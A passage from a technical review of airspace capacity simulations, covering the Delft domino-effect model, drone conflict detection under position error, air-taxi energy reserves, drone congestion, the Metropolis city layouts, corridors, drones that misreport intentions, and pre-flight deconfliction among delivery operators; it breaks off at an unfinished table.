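The correction m is another reason for caution. It divides the conflicts among full-length flights, including those of aircraft that were already partway across when the hour began, which spreads the conflicts over 1.79 times as many miles as the aircraft flew. If the measurement lasted much longer, m would approach 1 and the baseline maximum would drop from 147 to about 86, although the airspace would be the same. D at density 40 would then be 0.88, much higher than the simulations found. The model probably also errs in the other direction, because after each manoeuvre it treats the whole strip ahead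 as newly searched airspace, even though a turn of 2 degrees leaves most of the new strip overlapping the old one.

The figure of 147 is an extrapolation to nearly four times the highest simulated density, which was 40. The model is useful for comparing settings and showing how steeply conflicts multiply, but the exact maximum is much less certain. The Delft team calls it theoretical and expects weather, airline costs and public tolerance of risk to set a lower practical limit.

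### When avoidance reduces the number of conflicts

The formula for D can never give a negative number, but D measured in simulations is sometimes negative. *The Relationship Between Traffic Stability and Capacity for Decentralized Airspace* (Sunil, Maas and colleagues, 2016) reports earlier simulations in which avoidance lowered the total number of conflicts at some densities. MVP pushes aircraft away from crowded spots, so they spread out and meet fewer others. As traffic grew, D fell below zero at low densities, then rose back above zero at very high densities.

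They propose a formula with three factors that allows for this:

D = (change in conflict probability) × (change in total flying time) × 1 / (1 − E) − 1

E, like c × k above, is the number of new conflicts expected during one manoeuvre. The first factor falls below 1 when avoidance spreads the traffic out, and if it falls far enough, D is negative. The three curves relating these factors to density are hypotheses, so the formula shows why D can be negative but cannot be used to predict at which densities.

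By contrast, *CAMDA* considers a net reduction unlikely unless density is fairly low and the software also includes conflict prevention. Conflict prevention stops an aircraft from turning, climbing or changing speed if the change would create a new conflict within the look-ahead time. The 2017 simulations had no such rule.

Sunil and colleagues also extended the model to three dimensions in *CAMDA*. They fixed the problem at the edges by counting conflicts only in a cylinder in the middle of the simulated airspace, where every aircraft had traffic on all sides. Densities ranged from 8 to 80 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles across all altitudes combined, compared with a peak of 32 over the Netherlands above 18,000 feet in 2017. They replaced the calculated k with the extra distance that aircraft flew per conflict, fitted to the simulations.

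The number of conflicts per mile was about the same with and without avoidance up to a density of about 40. Above that, conflicts were more frequent with avoidance. The team suspect that chains of conflicts gather in some parts of the airspace, but they consider the effect too small to change the estimated maximum much.

When the simulated aircraft resolved conflicts only by changing their vertical speed, the maximum density was a third of what it was when they changed heading and speed. Airliners cruise within a narrow band of heights but may be many miles apart horizontally, so a climb or descent is more likely to bring an aircraft near another. This is a concern for TCAS, whose advisories are all vertical, although pilots receive them far less often than the simulated aircraft resolved conflicts. Varying the aircraft's speeds between 350 and 450 knots, instead of setting them all to 400,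 changed the maximum density by less than 5 per cent.

In *CAMDA*, look-ahead time also mattered much less than separation. This is partly because *CAMDA* doubled the vertical minimum along with the horizontal one, which quadruples the airspace each aircraft searches. The formula also includes extra miles flown but not extra miles searched, so look-ahead time almost cancels out of it. The gain from a shorter look-ahead is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

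### What a shorter look-ahead costs

An aircraft that sees a conflict later has to turn harder. In the example above, a shift of 1.5 miles takes 18 knots with five minutes' warning and 36 knots with two and a half. The aircraft also has fewer chances to notice the conflict, which matters most for small drones because their separation minimum may be barely larger than the error in their reported positions.

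Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms*, studied conflict detection for drones that must stay 50 metres apart. They added random errors to the positions or velocities that the drones broadcast and repeated the calculation 10,000 times for each encounter. When a conflict was exactly 15 seconds away, the limit of the software's look-ahead, the software detected it 46.6 per cent of the time with position errors and 48.3 per cent with velocity errors. The chance of detection rises as the drones get closer, and the software checks again every time it receives new positions.

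A conflict goes unnoticed only if every check misses it. For two drones that would pass 45 metres apart, just inside the minimum separation, the chance of a missed conflict was 0.319 per cent with a five-second look-ahead, 0.089 per cent with six seconds and 0.025 per cent with seven. Each extra second gives the software one more check, which misses about 28 per cent of the time.

These conflicts are nearly harmless, since the drones would enter the 50-metre zone by only 5 metres. The software detects conflicts that point closer to the centre much more reliably. The percentages are still probably too low. Rahman and colleagues used a standard deviation of 6.1 metres in each direction, which corresponds to an error radius of 15 metres, but the specification they cite allows 30. With a 30-metre radius, the chance of missing the conflict with a five-second look-ahead would be around 1 per cent.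 The calculation also treats each second's error as independent, but errors in satellite positions drift slowly, so a drone that misses a conflict once is more likely to miss it again.

Position error also affects which manoeuvre works best. Rahman and colleagues compared MVP with a velocity obstacle method, which picks the smallest change in velocity that takes the drone out of conflict. The two did equally well when the drones' headings differed by 30 degrees, but not when the headings differed by only 2 degrees and both drones flew at 20 knots. In simulations of that second case with position errors, more than 98 per cent of the MVP runs ended with the drones over 50 metres apart, while about 96 per cent of the velocity obstacle runs ended with them closer than that.

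Drones flying almost side by side at the same speed hardly move relative to each other, so a small measurement error can change which side the other drone seems to be passing on. The velocity obstacle method makes a drone change course so little that the next reading may send it back the other way. The modified voltage potential (MVP) method increases the predicted passing distance, and later readings then usually give the same direction. A few runs still ended with the drones passing almost 0 metres apart.

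Rahman and colleagues limited these encounters to two drones because earlier research found that most conflicts involve only two aircraft, even in dense airspace. Their results show how position error weakens one manoeuvre, but not how it affects a chain of them. A drone that misses a conflict at first has less time to avoid it and must turn more sharply, and one that turns unnecessarily flies through airspace it did not need, so both errors could raise D.

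### The energy cost of avoidance

Detours matter more to battery-powered aircraft than to airliners, because batteries leave little energy in reserve. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces*, simulated air taxis that take off vertically and cruise on wings, modelled on the six-rotor Joby S4. The aircraft flew at 157 knots and 2,000 feet through a circular area 10 nautical miles in radius. They resolved conflicts using MVP, with a minimum separation of 0.6 nautical miles and a look-ahead of 90 seconds. Between 10 and 60 aircraft started in the area at once, and Zongo and Wei ran 200 simulations at each of 11 traffic levels, for about 71,767 flights.

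| Aircraft at the start | Median extra energy | 95 per cent of flights used less than | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98% | 4.51% | 6.98% |
| 20 | 0.94% | 3.84% | 12.56% |
| 40 | 1.13% | 4.38% | 22.97% |
| 60 | 1.44% | 5.30% | 44.23% |

No flight had a near mid-air collision. A typical flight used very little extra energy at any density, but the worst flight used six times as much with 60 aircraft as with 10. The worst flights met several aircraft in succession and kept manoeuvring. The share of aircraft that began without any conflict fell from 87 per cent with 10 aircraft to 38 per cent with 60.

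The Delft formula suggests why most flights got through easily. With a 90-second look-ahead, an air taxi projects its path 3.9 miles ahead. Without the correction for one hour of measurement, the formula gives a maximum density of about 133 aircraft in the circle. Even 60 aircraft is less than half of that, with D at about 0.8. The small separation minimum and short look-ahead allow a density far above the maximum for the airliners in the Delft model.

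Zongo and Wei recommend an energy reserve of 4 to 5 per cent, which would cover about 95 per cent of flights. At the highest density, even a 5 per cent reserve would cover slightly fewer. They also trained a neural network to predict each flight's extra energy use from the traffic at the start. It explained only 22 per cent of the variation, because most of the extra energy depends on later encounters.

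The method leaves out some of the energy used to avoid conflicts. Zongo and Wei divided the energy each aircraft used by the length of its path. If that means the path it actually flew, the extra distance of a detour does not raise the result, which mainly reflects the extra energy used by flying faster or slower than the most efficient speed. The simulated aircraft also left the circle without being replaced, so traffic thinned out during each run. The simulations covered only cruise, although conflicts near landing sites would probably use more energy, and nobody has checked the power model against flight tests.

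### When manoeuvring drones stop arriving

Air traffic can also fail by becoming slow. On a motorway, adding cars raises the number that get through each hour until the road becomes congested, and then the number falls. In *A Throughput-Based Capacity Metric for Low-Altitude Airspace* (2018), Bulusu, Sengupta and colleagues asked whether drones behave the same way. Throughput here is the number of drones that complete their crossing per minute.

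The simulation covered a square 0.5 km wide, with drones entering and leaving at random points on its edges. All the drones flew at the same height, with a normal speed of 15 m/s and a separation minimum of 5 or 10 metres. The study compared three avoidance methods. "Hover" slows a drone to a stop on its route. "Potential field", from the same family of methods as MVP, repels drones from each other. "ICb" uses software based on a NASA detect-and-avoid system to choose the manoeuvre that causes the fewest secondary conflicts with the smallest detour.

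| | Hover | Potential field | ICb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow at peak throughput (drones per minute) | 60–80 | 40–60 | 60–80 |
| Extra travel time near the peak | 1% | About 3% | 0.8% |
| Longest average extra travel time | 3% | 10% | 1.2% |
| Losses of separation beyond the peak | Rise fast | Stay below 4 | Rise fast |

Throughput peaked and then fell with all three methods. Hover and ICb reached about 50 completed crossings a minute. At that rate, roughly 25 drones are in the square at once, or 100 per square kilometre. This is about nine times the density in the most extreme Italian scenario.

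Losses of separation appeared only when throughput peaked or afterwards. If real traffic behaves this way, an operator could take falling throughput as a warning to limit arrivals before safety suffers. But this order probably depends on the avoidance method. With hover, many losses of separation involved drones that had almost stopped and were not in much danger. With ICb, drones had fewer safe manoeuvres to choose from as more of them accumulated. The potential field method kept drones well apart by pushing them out of the square, as MVP did in the Delft simulations. In a city, the surrounding districts would have to absorb that traffic.

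Bulusu and colleagues did not simulate wind, position errors, buildings or changes of height. At the peak, more drones were entering the square than leaving it. Drones were probably still accumulating at the end, so the position of the peak may depend on how long the simulation ran.

Chen, Chen and Geroliminis (2026), in *Network Traffic Dynamics in Urban Low-Altitude Air Transport*, avoided this problem by holding the number of drones nearly constant. Their drones flew between random points, on average about 530 metres apart, in a cube of airspace 1 km on each side. Each drone moved at up to 20 m/s towards its destination and away from any drone within 67.5 metres. The software admitted new drones only while the total was below a set limit. The team raised this limit from 1 to 301 in steps, kept each step for 20 minutes, and repeated the experiment ten times.

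The number of completed trips per second peaked at about 121 drones. Up to that number, drones flew nearly straight and slowed down gradually. Above it, detours grew until the average path was about twice as long as the direct route. In the most crowded airspace, drones kept moving but made almost no progress towards their destinations on average, because the advance of some was offset by others being pushed back.

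The peak came when the average distance from a drone to its nearest neighbour fell to 64.7 metres, just below the distance at which drones react to each other. The average was 89.1 metres with 41 drones and 60.7 metres with 161. Once there were more than 121 drones, most therefore had to react to at least one other almost all the time. If this is the cause, congestion depends on the avoidance settings as well as the number of drones, and with a shorter reaction distance it would begin at a higher number of drones, much as a shorter look-ahead raises the maximum density in the Delft model. Chen and colleagues say they do not know whether the peak would also occur near the reaction distance with other avoidance methods.

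Congestion also lingered in a separate experiment, capped at 150 drones, in which the team increased departures quickly and then cut them back. With the same number in the air, drones flew more slowly while traffic was thinning out than while it was building up. An operator who waits until throughput falls would have to reduce traffic well below the peak to get it moving again.

The study measures lost throughput and does not count collisions or losses of separation. Throughput alone cannot show whether a cube full of drones that push each other around without arriving is safe or close to failure. The drones might stay safe at least until their batteries run low, but the pushes from many neighbours can also cancel out just when a drone needs to move.

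Chen and colleagues also gave some drones priority, as an operator might for medical deliveries. Priority drones held their course where they could, and standard drones made more of the avoidance manoeuvres. In dense traffic the standard drones made much less progress and stayed in the air longer, so they made up a growing share of the traffic even though their share of departures stayed the same. In the scenarios tested, mixing the two classes could raise the total number of completed trips.

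## Airspace layouts and central planning in the Metropolis city simulations

In most of the simulations so far, aircraft flew straight towards their destinations and avoided whatever they met. A regulator could also restrict where aircraft may fly, or have a central planner remove conflicts before take-off. The European Commission paid for two research projects, Metropolis and Metropolis 2, that tested these ideas over simulated cities. In each project, the researchers simulated the same demand for flights under several sets of rules and counted the conflicts and losses of separation.

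When the first Metropolis project began, researchers disagreed about whether rules on routes help at all. Supporters of free routing argue that airspace holds more aircraft when it has fewer constraints, because direct routes shorten flights and spread traffic over all the available space, while fixed routes concentrate it. Supporters of structure argue that set routes make traffic predictable, because aircraft going the same way rarely meet. They add that if every aircraft flies a set path at a set time, planners can remove conflicts in advance. In *The Influence of Traffic Structure on Airspace Capacity*, Sunil, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) tested both views and examined whether one approach overtakes the other as traffic grows.

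### Four layouts over one city

The first project's city is fictional, and its commuters travel in small personal aircraft. Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017) describe it more fully in *Analysis of Airspace Structure and Capacity for Decentralized Separation Using Fast-Time Simulations*. The city covers 1,600 square nautical miles and has 1,600 landing sites, and an average trip is 30 nautical miles at 120 knots. The simulations use four traffic levels, with 2,625, 3,375, 4,125 and 4,875 aircraft in the air at once. The highest level has a density of about 30,000 aircraft per 10,000 square nautical miles, nearly a thousand times the 2017 peak over the Netherlands. The separation minimum is correspondingly small, at 0.135 nautical miles (250 metres) horizontally and 150 feet vertically, and aircraft check for conflicts 60 seconds ahead.

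| Layout | Horizontal route | Cruising height | Avoidance in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Mix | Straight line | Whatever saves most energy | Turns, speed changes, climbs and descents |
| Layers | Straight line | Depends on heading | Turns and speed changes while cruising |
| Zones | One-way rings and spokes | Whatever saves most energy | Speed changes, climbs and descents |
| Tubes | Fixed network | Fixed by the network | None, except against rogue aircraft |

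In the Layers layout, each band of airspace is 300 feet high and is limited to aircraft heading within one 45-degree range. Eight bands cover all headings, and two such sets fit between 1,650 and 6,500 feet. Flights shorter than 22 nautical miles use the lower set.

The Tubes layout has 13 networks stacked on top of each other, with tubes just large enough for one aircraft. A flight books a time slot at every junction on its route, and no other aircraft may pass that junction during the slot. All aircraft in one network fly at the same speed, so aircraft that are far enough apart at the junctions stay far enough apart between them. Each new flight takes the shortest route that is still free at its planned departure time. If no route is free, the flight waits, and the simulation cancels it after 30 minutes.

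In the other three layouts, aircraft avoid each other with MVP, the method from the Delft model, and follow a conflict prevention rule that stops them from turning into a new conflict. The team also added a steady wind of 12 to 22 knots, which was not included in the route planning. They ran every combination of layout and traffic level six times with avoidance and six times without, simulating more than six million flights in total.

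### Why layers beat tubes

Conflicts and losses of separation per flight rose with traffic in all four layouts and were much more common in Zones and Tubes than in Full Mix and Layers. Layers was the safest overall. It used slightly more energy than Full Mix because aircraft could not always cruise at their best height. Tubes used the most energy.

Sunil and colleagues attribute the success of Layers to lower relative speeds, and the gas model can be used to estimate how large the effect could be. Aircraft flying at 120 knots on random headings have a mean relative speed of 153 knots. If their headings all lie within 45 degrees of each other, the mean is about 31 knots, so cruising aircraft should have a fifth as many conflicts at the same density. The real gain was probably smaller, because climbing and descending aircraft were exempt from the heading rule and crossed other layers.

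Layers also performed best on the domino effect parameter, D. At the lowest traffic level, D was negative in Full Mix, Layers and Zones, meaning that avoidance reduced the number of conflicts. As traffic grew, D became positive in Full Mix and settled at about 0.5. In Zones, it rose sharply as traffic increased from 4,125 to 4,875 aircraft. In Layers, it rose but stayed negative throughout.

These values of D probably make avoidance look more effective than it was. Straight-line projection also reports a conflict when an aircraft is about to level off or turn and would have missed the other one anyway. The conflict prevention rule stops some of these false conflicts from arising, but it was active only in the runs with avoidance, so D counts their absence as a benefit of avoidance. This affects all three layouts, so it does not explain why Layers did better than Full Mix. It may help explain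 why D levelled off in Full Mix, where the Delft formula predicts that it would rise more and more steeply.

Tubes did badly because its planner, which had removed every conflict before take-off, did not account for wind. An aircraft that failed to correct for a 12-knot tailwind would be 0.2 nautical miles ahead of schedule after one minute, more than the separation minimum. The network packed aircraft tightly, and they had no way to avoid each other once they drifted off schedule, so many conflicts became losses of separation.

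At the highest demand, Tubes also delayed or cancelled so many flights that it handled fewer than the other layouts did at the second-lowest demand. Its airspace was still the most crowded of the four. When the shortest route was full, flights took longer routes and stayed in the air longer, which filled the network further.

Tubes is a fair test of rigid routes with simple planning but a weak test of planning in general, because each flight chose its own route at departure, first come, first served. Sunil and colleagues chose this simpler method because commuters would want to leave whenever they liked. They point out that earlier studies with good results for planned routes generally optimized all the flights together, with knowledge of future demand.

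None of the layouts was safe by present aviation standards. In the three layouts that used avoidance, it kept more than 90 per cent of conflicts from becoming losses of separation, but many losses still occurred. The team ranked the layouts but deliberately gave no capacity for any of them.

### Aircraft that ignore the rules

In a separate experiment with 3,375 aircraft in the air, the team added 4, 8, 16 or 32 rogue aircraft, which kept changing heading and height and never gave way. Other aircraft had to stay seven times as far from them horizontally and four times as far vertically as from normal traffic.

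In every layout, conflicts and losses of separation with rogue aircraft rose in proportion to the number of rogues. In Full Mix, Layers and Zones, total losses per flight barely changed, since the avoidance software treated a rogue as one more aircraft to avoid and even 32 rogues made up only about 1 per cent of the traffic.

Rogue aircraft affected Tubes differently. Normal aircraft could slow down or speed up to avoid a rogue, which reduced losses of separation with the rogues. But an aircraft that changed speed then missed its slots at the junctions ahead and lost separation with normal aircraft that were keeping to theirs. With rogues present, Tubes had the most losses per flight of any layout. Wider time slots would help, but fewer flights would fit into the network. The Delft model shows the same kind of chain reaction, but in Tubes the disturbance spreads through a timetable.

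### Planning before take-off or avoiding in flight

The second project examined whether a central planner or the drones themselves should keep drones apart. A central planner can track all the traffic, but as Rahman and colleagues note, it depends on infrastructure and reliable communication and becomes harder to run as traffic grows. Drones that separate themselves avoid those problems but detect only their surroundings, so one drone's avoidance maneuver may cause a conflict for another.

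The simulations were set in Vienna, in a cylinder of airspace 8 kilometres wide and 500 feet high. In the centre, drones had to fly along the streets. Further out, they could fly freely above the buildings, except over restricted areas. The drones were based on the Matrice 600 Pro, flew at 20 or 30 knots, and had to stay 32 metres apart horizontally or 25 feet apart vertically.

*Metropolis 2*, a summary by NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory that took part, gives a density of up to 5,000 drones over Vienna in one hour. The joint results paper, *Metropolis II*, by Veytia, Badea and colleagues, lists five traffic levels of 1,660, 3,340, 4,990, 6,650 and 8,290 drones. It describes these figures both as drones in flight at the same time and as drones per scenario. The second description fits better, because all take-offs fell within the first hour and a flight across the whole area takes only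 9 to 13 minutes. If 8,290 drones took off in an hour and flew for ten minutes each, about 1,400 would be in the air at once, or 27 per square kilometre, which is around 30 times the highest density in the first project.

Three teams each designed a complete system. Patrinopoulou, Daramouskas and colleagues, in *Metropolis II*, describe how the systems work:

- Under central planning, one authority plans every flight. It assigns drones to 16 height layers so as to leave as few conflicts as possible, then delays departures to remove the rest. The design included a central service to correct drones in flight, but the simulated version left it out.
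- Under self-separation, drones do not know each other's flight plans. Each one finds its own route and avoids others by changing speed or height. A central service watches the traffic over the streets and can discourage drones from entering crowded ones.
- The hybrid plans routes centrally in the order of requested departure, and drones also avoid each other in flight. The planner separates drones horizontally, while the drones themselves use spare height layers to get out of each other's way, so that the two methods interfere less.

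The team ran each system nine times at each traffic level.

| | Central planning | Hybrid | Self-separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per flight | Fewest | Slightly more | About ten times as many at the two highest levels |
| Losses of separation | Similar to self-separation | Fewest at every level | Similar to central planning, slightly more at the highest level |
| Flight time | Steady as traffic grows | Longest | Gets longer as traffic grows |
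| Delay | Low | Highest, and rises fast | Low, and rises slightly |

Self-separation had far more conflicts than central planning but about as many losses of separation, so each of its conflicts was roughly a tenth as likely to end in a loss.

The results with wind are harder to reconcile with those of the first project. Central planning had few additional losses in winds of 1 and 3 knots, and more at 5 knots. Relative to the drones' speed, a 3-knot wind is about as strong as the lighter winds that disrupted Tubes. Central planning may have done better because it planned all the flights together and did not pack drones into tubes. The simulated wind changed the drones' speed but did not push them sideways.

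Veytia and colleagues also added 33, 66 or 100 rogue drones, which followed the streets but ignored other aircraft. Losses of separation increased with the number of rogue drones in all three systems. The hybrid system had the fewest additional losses, and the other two were about equal.

### What the partners concluded

*Metropolis 2*, a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, emphasizes that central control of all flights was no safer than avoidance in flight, even without random disturbances. Central planning and self-separation led to similar numbers of losses of separation. This is surprising, because a planner with perfect information ought to leave no conflicts when nothing disturbs the plan. The remaining losses probably occurred because the simulated drones differed from the planner's model of a drone, for example in how they turned and climbed. If so, the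 result reflects the quality of this particular planner, and a better drone model could improve central planning.

Veytia and colleagues also report that planning alone and avoidance alone had nearly identical rates of loss, even after accounting for the number of drones over the streets, and that combining them did better. They suggest that the street network itself determines much of the risk when drones have few options for avoiding each other.

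The hybrid was consistently the safest system across traffic levels and with rogue drones, but it differed from the others in more than its combination of planning and avoidance. Its planner also penalised flying over the streets, so traffic moved to a "ring road" around the centre. Peak density over the streets was about half that of the other systems, which under the gas model would alone cut losses there to roughly a quarter. When Veytia and colleagues compared the systems at equal numbers of drones over the streets, the hybrid's lead shrank. Nobody tested the ring road with central planning or self-separation, so the simulations cannot show how much of the lead came from combining planning with avoidance.

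NLR, which led the hybrid team, reports that the hybrid had the highest safety and capacity, and recommends it for European cities. The safety claim fits the joint paper, but the capacity claim does not, at least if capacity means the density at which delays start to rise sharply. Veytia and colleagues write that the hybrid achieved its safety partly by sacrificing efficiency and capacity. Its planner had only half the cruising layers, because the drones needed the rest for avoidance, and its delays rose quickly with traffic. Veytia and colleagues propose a revised hybrid with less strict planning to let in more drones.

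The partners also differ on fairness. Self-separation spread delays most evenly, and CORDIS warns that strict advance planning may reduce access to the airspace. TU Delft (2022) published the simulation logs, so others could check how much the ring road contributed.

### How much structure helps

Sorting aircraft into layers by heading reduced conflicts with almost no drawback, although supporters of free routing had expected any structure to make matters worse. They were right that fixed routes concentrate traffic. In both the Zones and Tubes layouts, bottlenecks formed where routes crossed, and long detours kept aircraft in the air longer.

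The case for structure is strongest where it groups aircraft that are already flying in the same direction. Layers does this without changing their horizontal routes. The ring road over Vienna did it horizontally and helped, although the rings in Zones had done badly. This may be partly because the Vienna planner scheduled drones onto the ring before take-off, whereas aircraft in Zones merged as they arrived and could not turn to avoid each other. Drones that stayed off the Vienna ring also had to fly through narrow streets, while aircraft that stayed off the rings in the first project had open sky.

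The results also depend on demand. The first project simulated morning and evening rush hours, but its trips ran between sites across the whole city. Sunil and colleagues accept that fixed routes designed around a strong, stable traffic pattern might do better. Their finding that the same layout was best at every density applies only to the range they tested, in which the number of aircraft less than doubled.

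### Corridors that aircraft learn to share

Many plans for air taxis rely on corridors, which are fixed routes between landing sites, even though the Tubes layout performed poorly. *Corridor Design and Separation Definition in Advanced Air Mobility* (Vinogradov, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on corridor design. Only about a quarter dealt with how far apart the aircraft should be, and researchers often borrowed their separation standards from conventional aviation. Separation minimums larger than air taxis need would make corridors look less capable than they are.

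A corridor could work without a controller if the aircraft learned to line up. Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, trained simulated aircraft to do this by reinforcement learning. Each aircraft observes its own position in the corridor and the positions of its two nearest neighbours, and a neural network passes on information about aircraft further away. It earns reward for moving through the corridor and reaching its goal, and loses reward for coming within 300 metres of another aircraft. The aircraft learn together, so each one learns among others that react to it, unlike a level-1 pilot.

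The training used three aircraft at a time. Aloor and Balakrishnan then tested the same software with three, five and ten, in 100 random trials of each case. The corridors were 600 metres wide and 1.2 to 2 kilometres long.

| Corridor | Aircraft | Time spent too close to another aircraft | Aircraft that reached their goal within 150 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 3 | 1% | 99% |
| | 5 | 8% | 94% |
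| | 10 | 14% | 92% |
| Two in a row | 3 | 1% | 98% |
| | 5 | 6% | 97% |
| | 10 | 17% | 83% |
| One that splits in two | 3 | 2% | 90% |
| | 5 | 7% | 88% |
| | 10 | 12% | 87% |

No aircraft collided, and aircraft stayed inside the corridor at least 94 per cent of the time. The software learned to form orderly lines, which supports the claim that corridors don't always need central control. It was much worse at keeping aircraft apart when there were more of them. If aircraft met at random, each would spend 4.5 times as long too close to another in a group of ten as in a group of three. The measured time grew between 6 and 17 times, though these ratios are rough because the figures for three aircraft are rounded. Training with ten aircraft might help.

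Aloor and Balakrishnan use the time in the table to estimate how often an avoidance system would intervene because two aircraft came too close, but they did not simulate the interventions. In a corridor with ten aircraft, one that brakes or turns to avoid its neighbour may upset the spacing of those behind it, as happened in Tubes when aircraft avoided a rogue. The true need for intervention could therefore be higher than 17 per cent. The simulation was also two-dimensional, and it removed aircraft from the traffic once they reached their goal.

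All the aircraft ran the same software, which competing companies may not agree to do. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) simulates two delivery companies whose drones have different software and performance. Their routes over Frisco, Texas, merge at two points and cross at a third.

Aircraft can also follow a schedule at a crossing instead of learning how to share it. *Separation Assurance in Urban Air Mobility Systems using Shared Scheduling Protocols* (Wei and Neogi, 2025) applies rules that computers use to take turns on a shared network. Aircraft adjust their speed on the way to a crossing so that they pass it one at a time, without a central controller. In simulation, this eliminated violations of the separation minimum, but flights took longer as traffic grew. When some aircraft did not comply, the rules no longer guaranteed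 separation, though they still worked much better than having no rules.

### When an aircraft misreports its intentions

The rogue aircraft in both Metropolis projects broke the rules, but other aircraft always had the rogues' true positions. Systems in which drones announce their planned movements face a further risk, because a drone could fly differently from the plan it announced.

*PB-STDG* (Qu, Willig and Wu, 2026) shows why designers want drones to share their plans. It simulates drone roads of parallel one-way lanes, on which drones broadcast short radio messages and choose their own lane and speed. In an earlier version, the messages gave little more than position and velocity. A drone could not tell whether its neighbours were about to move into the same lane, so it often kept to its current lane and slowed down. With cautious settings, drones averaged 7.06 m/s, compared with a preferred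 speed of 12.5 m/s. When they ignored their neighbours' possible moves, they averaged 12.3 m/s, but 1.27 per cent of them collided.

The new version adds 12 bytes to each message, giving the drone's preferred speed, the lane it is moving into, the lane it eventually needs, and the time of its next decision. Each drone uses this information to predict what the drones ahead of it in the same 50-metre block will do, then makes its own choice. On a network of four roads and seven ramps, the average speed rose from 10.28 to 12.18 m/s, and the drones made about twice as many lane changes under similar settings. No drones collided, but the 50 runs probably contained only about 2,500 flight hours, so the result is still compatible with a true rate of about one collision every 800 hours. The simulation also assumed perfect satellite positioning.

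Qu and colleagues point out that a drone could gain priority by exaggerating its preferred speed. The software calculates a penalty for each lane, which includes the square of the difference between the drone's preferred speed and the speed it could fly there. If a drone with a preferred speed of 12 m/s is stuck behind another flying at 11 m/s, this term is 1 for staying in its lane. If it reports a preferred speed of 15 m/s instead, neighbouring drones calculate the term as 16, predict that it will move into a free lane, and leave that lane clear for it.

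The researchers consider false announcements by drones a relatively minor issue and did not simulate them. That seems reasonable for a false preferred speed, which would mostly slow down drones that report accurately. A false time for the next decision looks more dangerous, because the software ignores possible lane changes by neighbours that will not make a decision within the next half second. A drone that announced a later time and then changed lanes anyway could move into the same gap as a neighbour whose software had ignored that possibility. A software fault or a wrong clock could have the same effect.

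Qu and colleagues suggest that future versions should check the messages or keep track of which drones to trust. A drone could compare a neighbour's announced lane with where it goes, but a false preferred speed is harder to detect, because a drone slowed by traffic doesn't fly at its preferred speed.

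## Pre-flight coordination among delivery drones

Rival delivery companies in the Dallas area already share their flight plans before take-off. Their own software removes overlaps between the plans as part of unmanned traffic management (UTM), without a central planner like the one in the simulated flights over Vienna.

Unlike a manoeuvre in the air, a change to a flight plan on the ground cannot set off a chain of others. A new flight has to fit around the plans already accepted, and none of those has to change.

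### How operators share and check their plans

The Dallas companies follow a procedure from ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021). Each operator works through a service supplier, software that the operator runs itself or gets from another company.

1. The supplier describes the flight as a chain of overlapping blocks of airspace. Each block has a start time, the earliest moment the drone could enter, and an end time, the latest moment it could leave. A drone that flies less accurately needs larger blocks.
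2. The supplier asks a shared discovery service which other suppliers have plans nearby. The service stores only rough locations and contact details, so the supplier then gets the exact blocks from the other suppliers directly.
3. The supplier compares the plans. Two plans overlap if a block from one shares any point in space with a block from the other at the same time.
4. If the plans overlap, the operator changes the new one. Regulators can give some flights priority or allow certain overlaps. Otherwise the flight planned first keeps its blocks. The standard does not say how to find a new plan, and if there is none, the drone stays on the ground.
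5. During the flight, the supplier can compare the drone's reported position with its blocks. If the drone leaves them or stops reporting, the supplier publishes new blocks that show where it may go and notifies suppliers with flights nearby.
6. Over many flights, the supplier checks whether the operator's drones stay inside their blocks often enough to meet the safety target.

Suppose a drone flying at 15 m/s takes 20 seconds to cross a 300-metre block of airspace, and its supplier adds a margin of ten seconds at each end. The supplier reserves the block from 14:00:00 to 14:00:40. Another company then submits a plan that needs the same block from 14:00:35, including the same margins. The plans overlap by five seconds, so the second drone has to leave slightly later or take another route.

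ASTM calls such an overlap a conflict, but it is much less serious than the conflicts in the Delft simulations. If both drones flew exactly as planned, the second would enter the block 15 seconds after the first left it.

The warnings in step 5 come from a separate service that suppliers do not have to offer. Unmanned Airspace's *MAAP*, a summary of a report from Virginia Tech's drone test centre, lists overlap detection and the long-run checks in step 6 as the services in the first Dallas rollout. If those were the only two, a company whose drone strayed would not have warned nearby operators through the system.

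### How much coordination lowers the risk

In *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, Evans, Egorov and colleagues at Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory simulated pre-flight coordination among delivery drones. The drones cruised at 15 m/s between 150 and 400 feet, and random errors in speed, heading and height pushed them off their planned paths. When a new plan overlapped with accepted ones, the software delayed its departure until no overlaps remained. Coordination was the only protection in the model, so the drones did not react to each other in flight.

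The team tested two patterns of traffic, with between 100 and 600 departures an hour.

| | Simple pattern | Denver pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 25 km by 25 km | 5 km by 5 km |
| Flights | Round trips between random points | 50% parcel deliveries from warehouses, 20% inspections along roads and railways, 15% one-way trips, 15% round trips |
| Flight hours simulated for each setting | About 28,000 | About 400,000 |
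| Collisions prevented if everyone takes part | About 99% | About 99% |
| Share of this benefit lost if a quarter of flights do not take part | 25% | 41% |

Evans and colleagues defined a collision as two drones coming within 3 metres of each other horizontally. Collisions were too rare to count directly, so the team counted passes within 42.5 metres, the average width of a block, and multiplied by 0.176, the share of such passes that ended in a collision when nobody coordinated. The share is probably lower in coordinated traffic, where many close passes would be between drones flying roughly where they should in neighbouring blocks. The 99 per cent may therefore be an underestimate.

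The collision counts are much less reliable than the percentage. The definitions give no vertical distance, so the simulation may have ignored height and counted drones that passed safely above one another as collisions. The Denver graph's scale fits that reading. It runs to 200,000 collisions a year, and a gas model without height gives about 100,000 a year for 600 uncoordinated flights an hour. The error would affect traffic with and without coordination, so it would matter less for the percentage.

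### Why participation matters most

Coordination protects a pair of drones only if both operators share their plans. If 75 per cent of flights take part and pairs form at random, both drones take part in only 56 per cent of pairs. In the table, coordination is assumed to prevent 99 per cent of collisions in those pairs and none in the others.

| Flights taking part | Pairs in which both take part | Collisions remaining |
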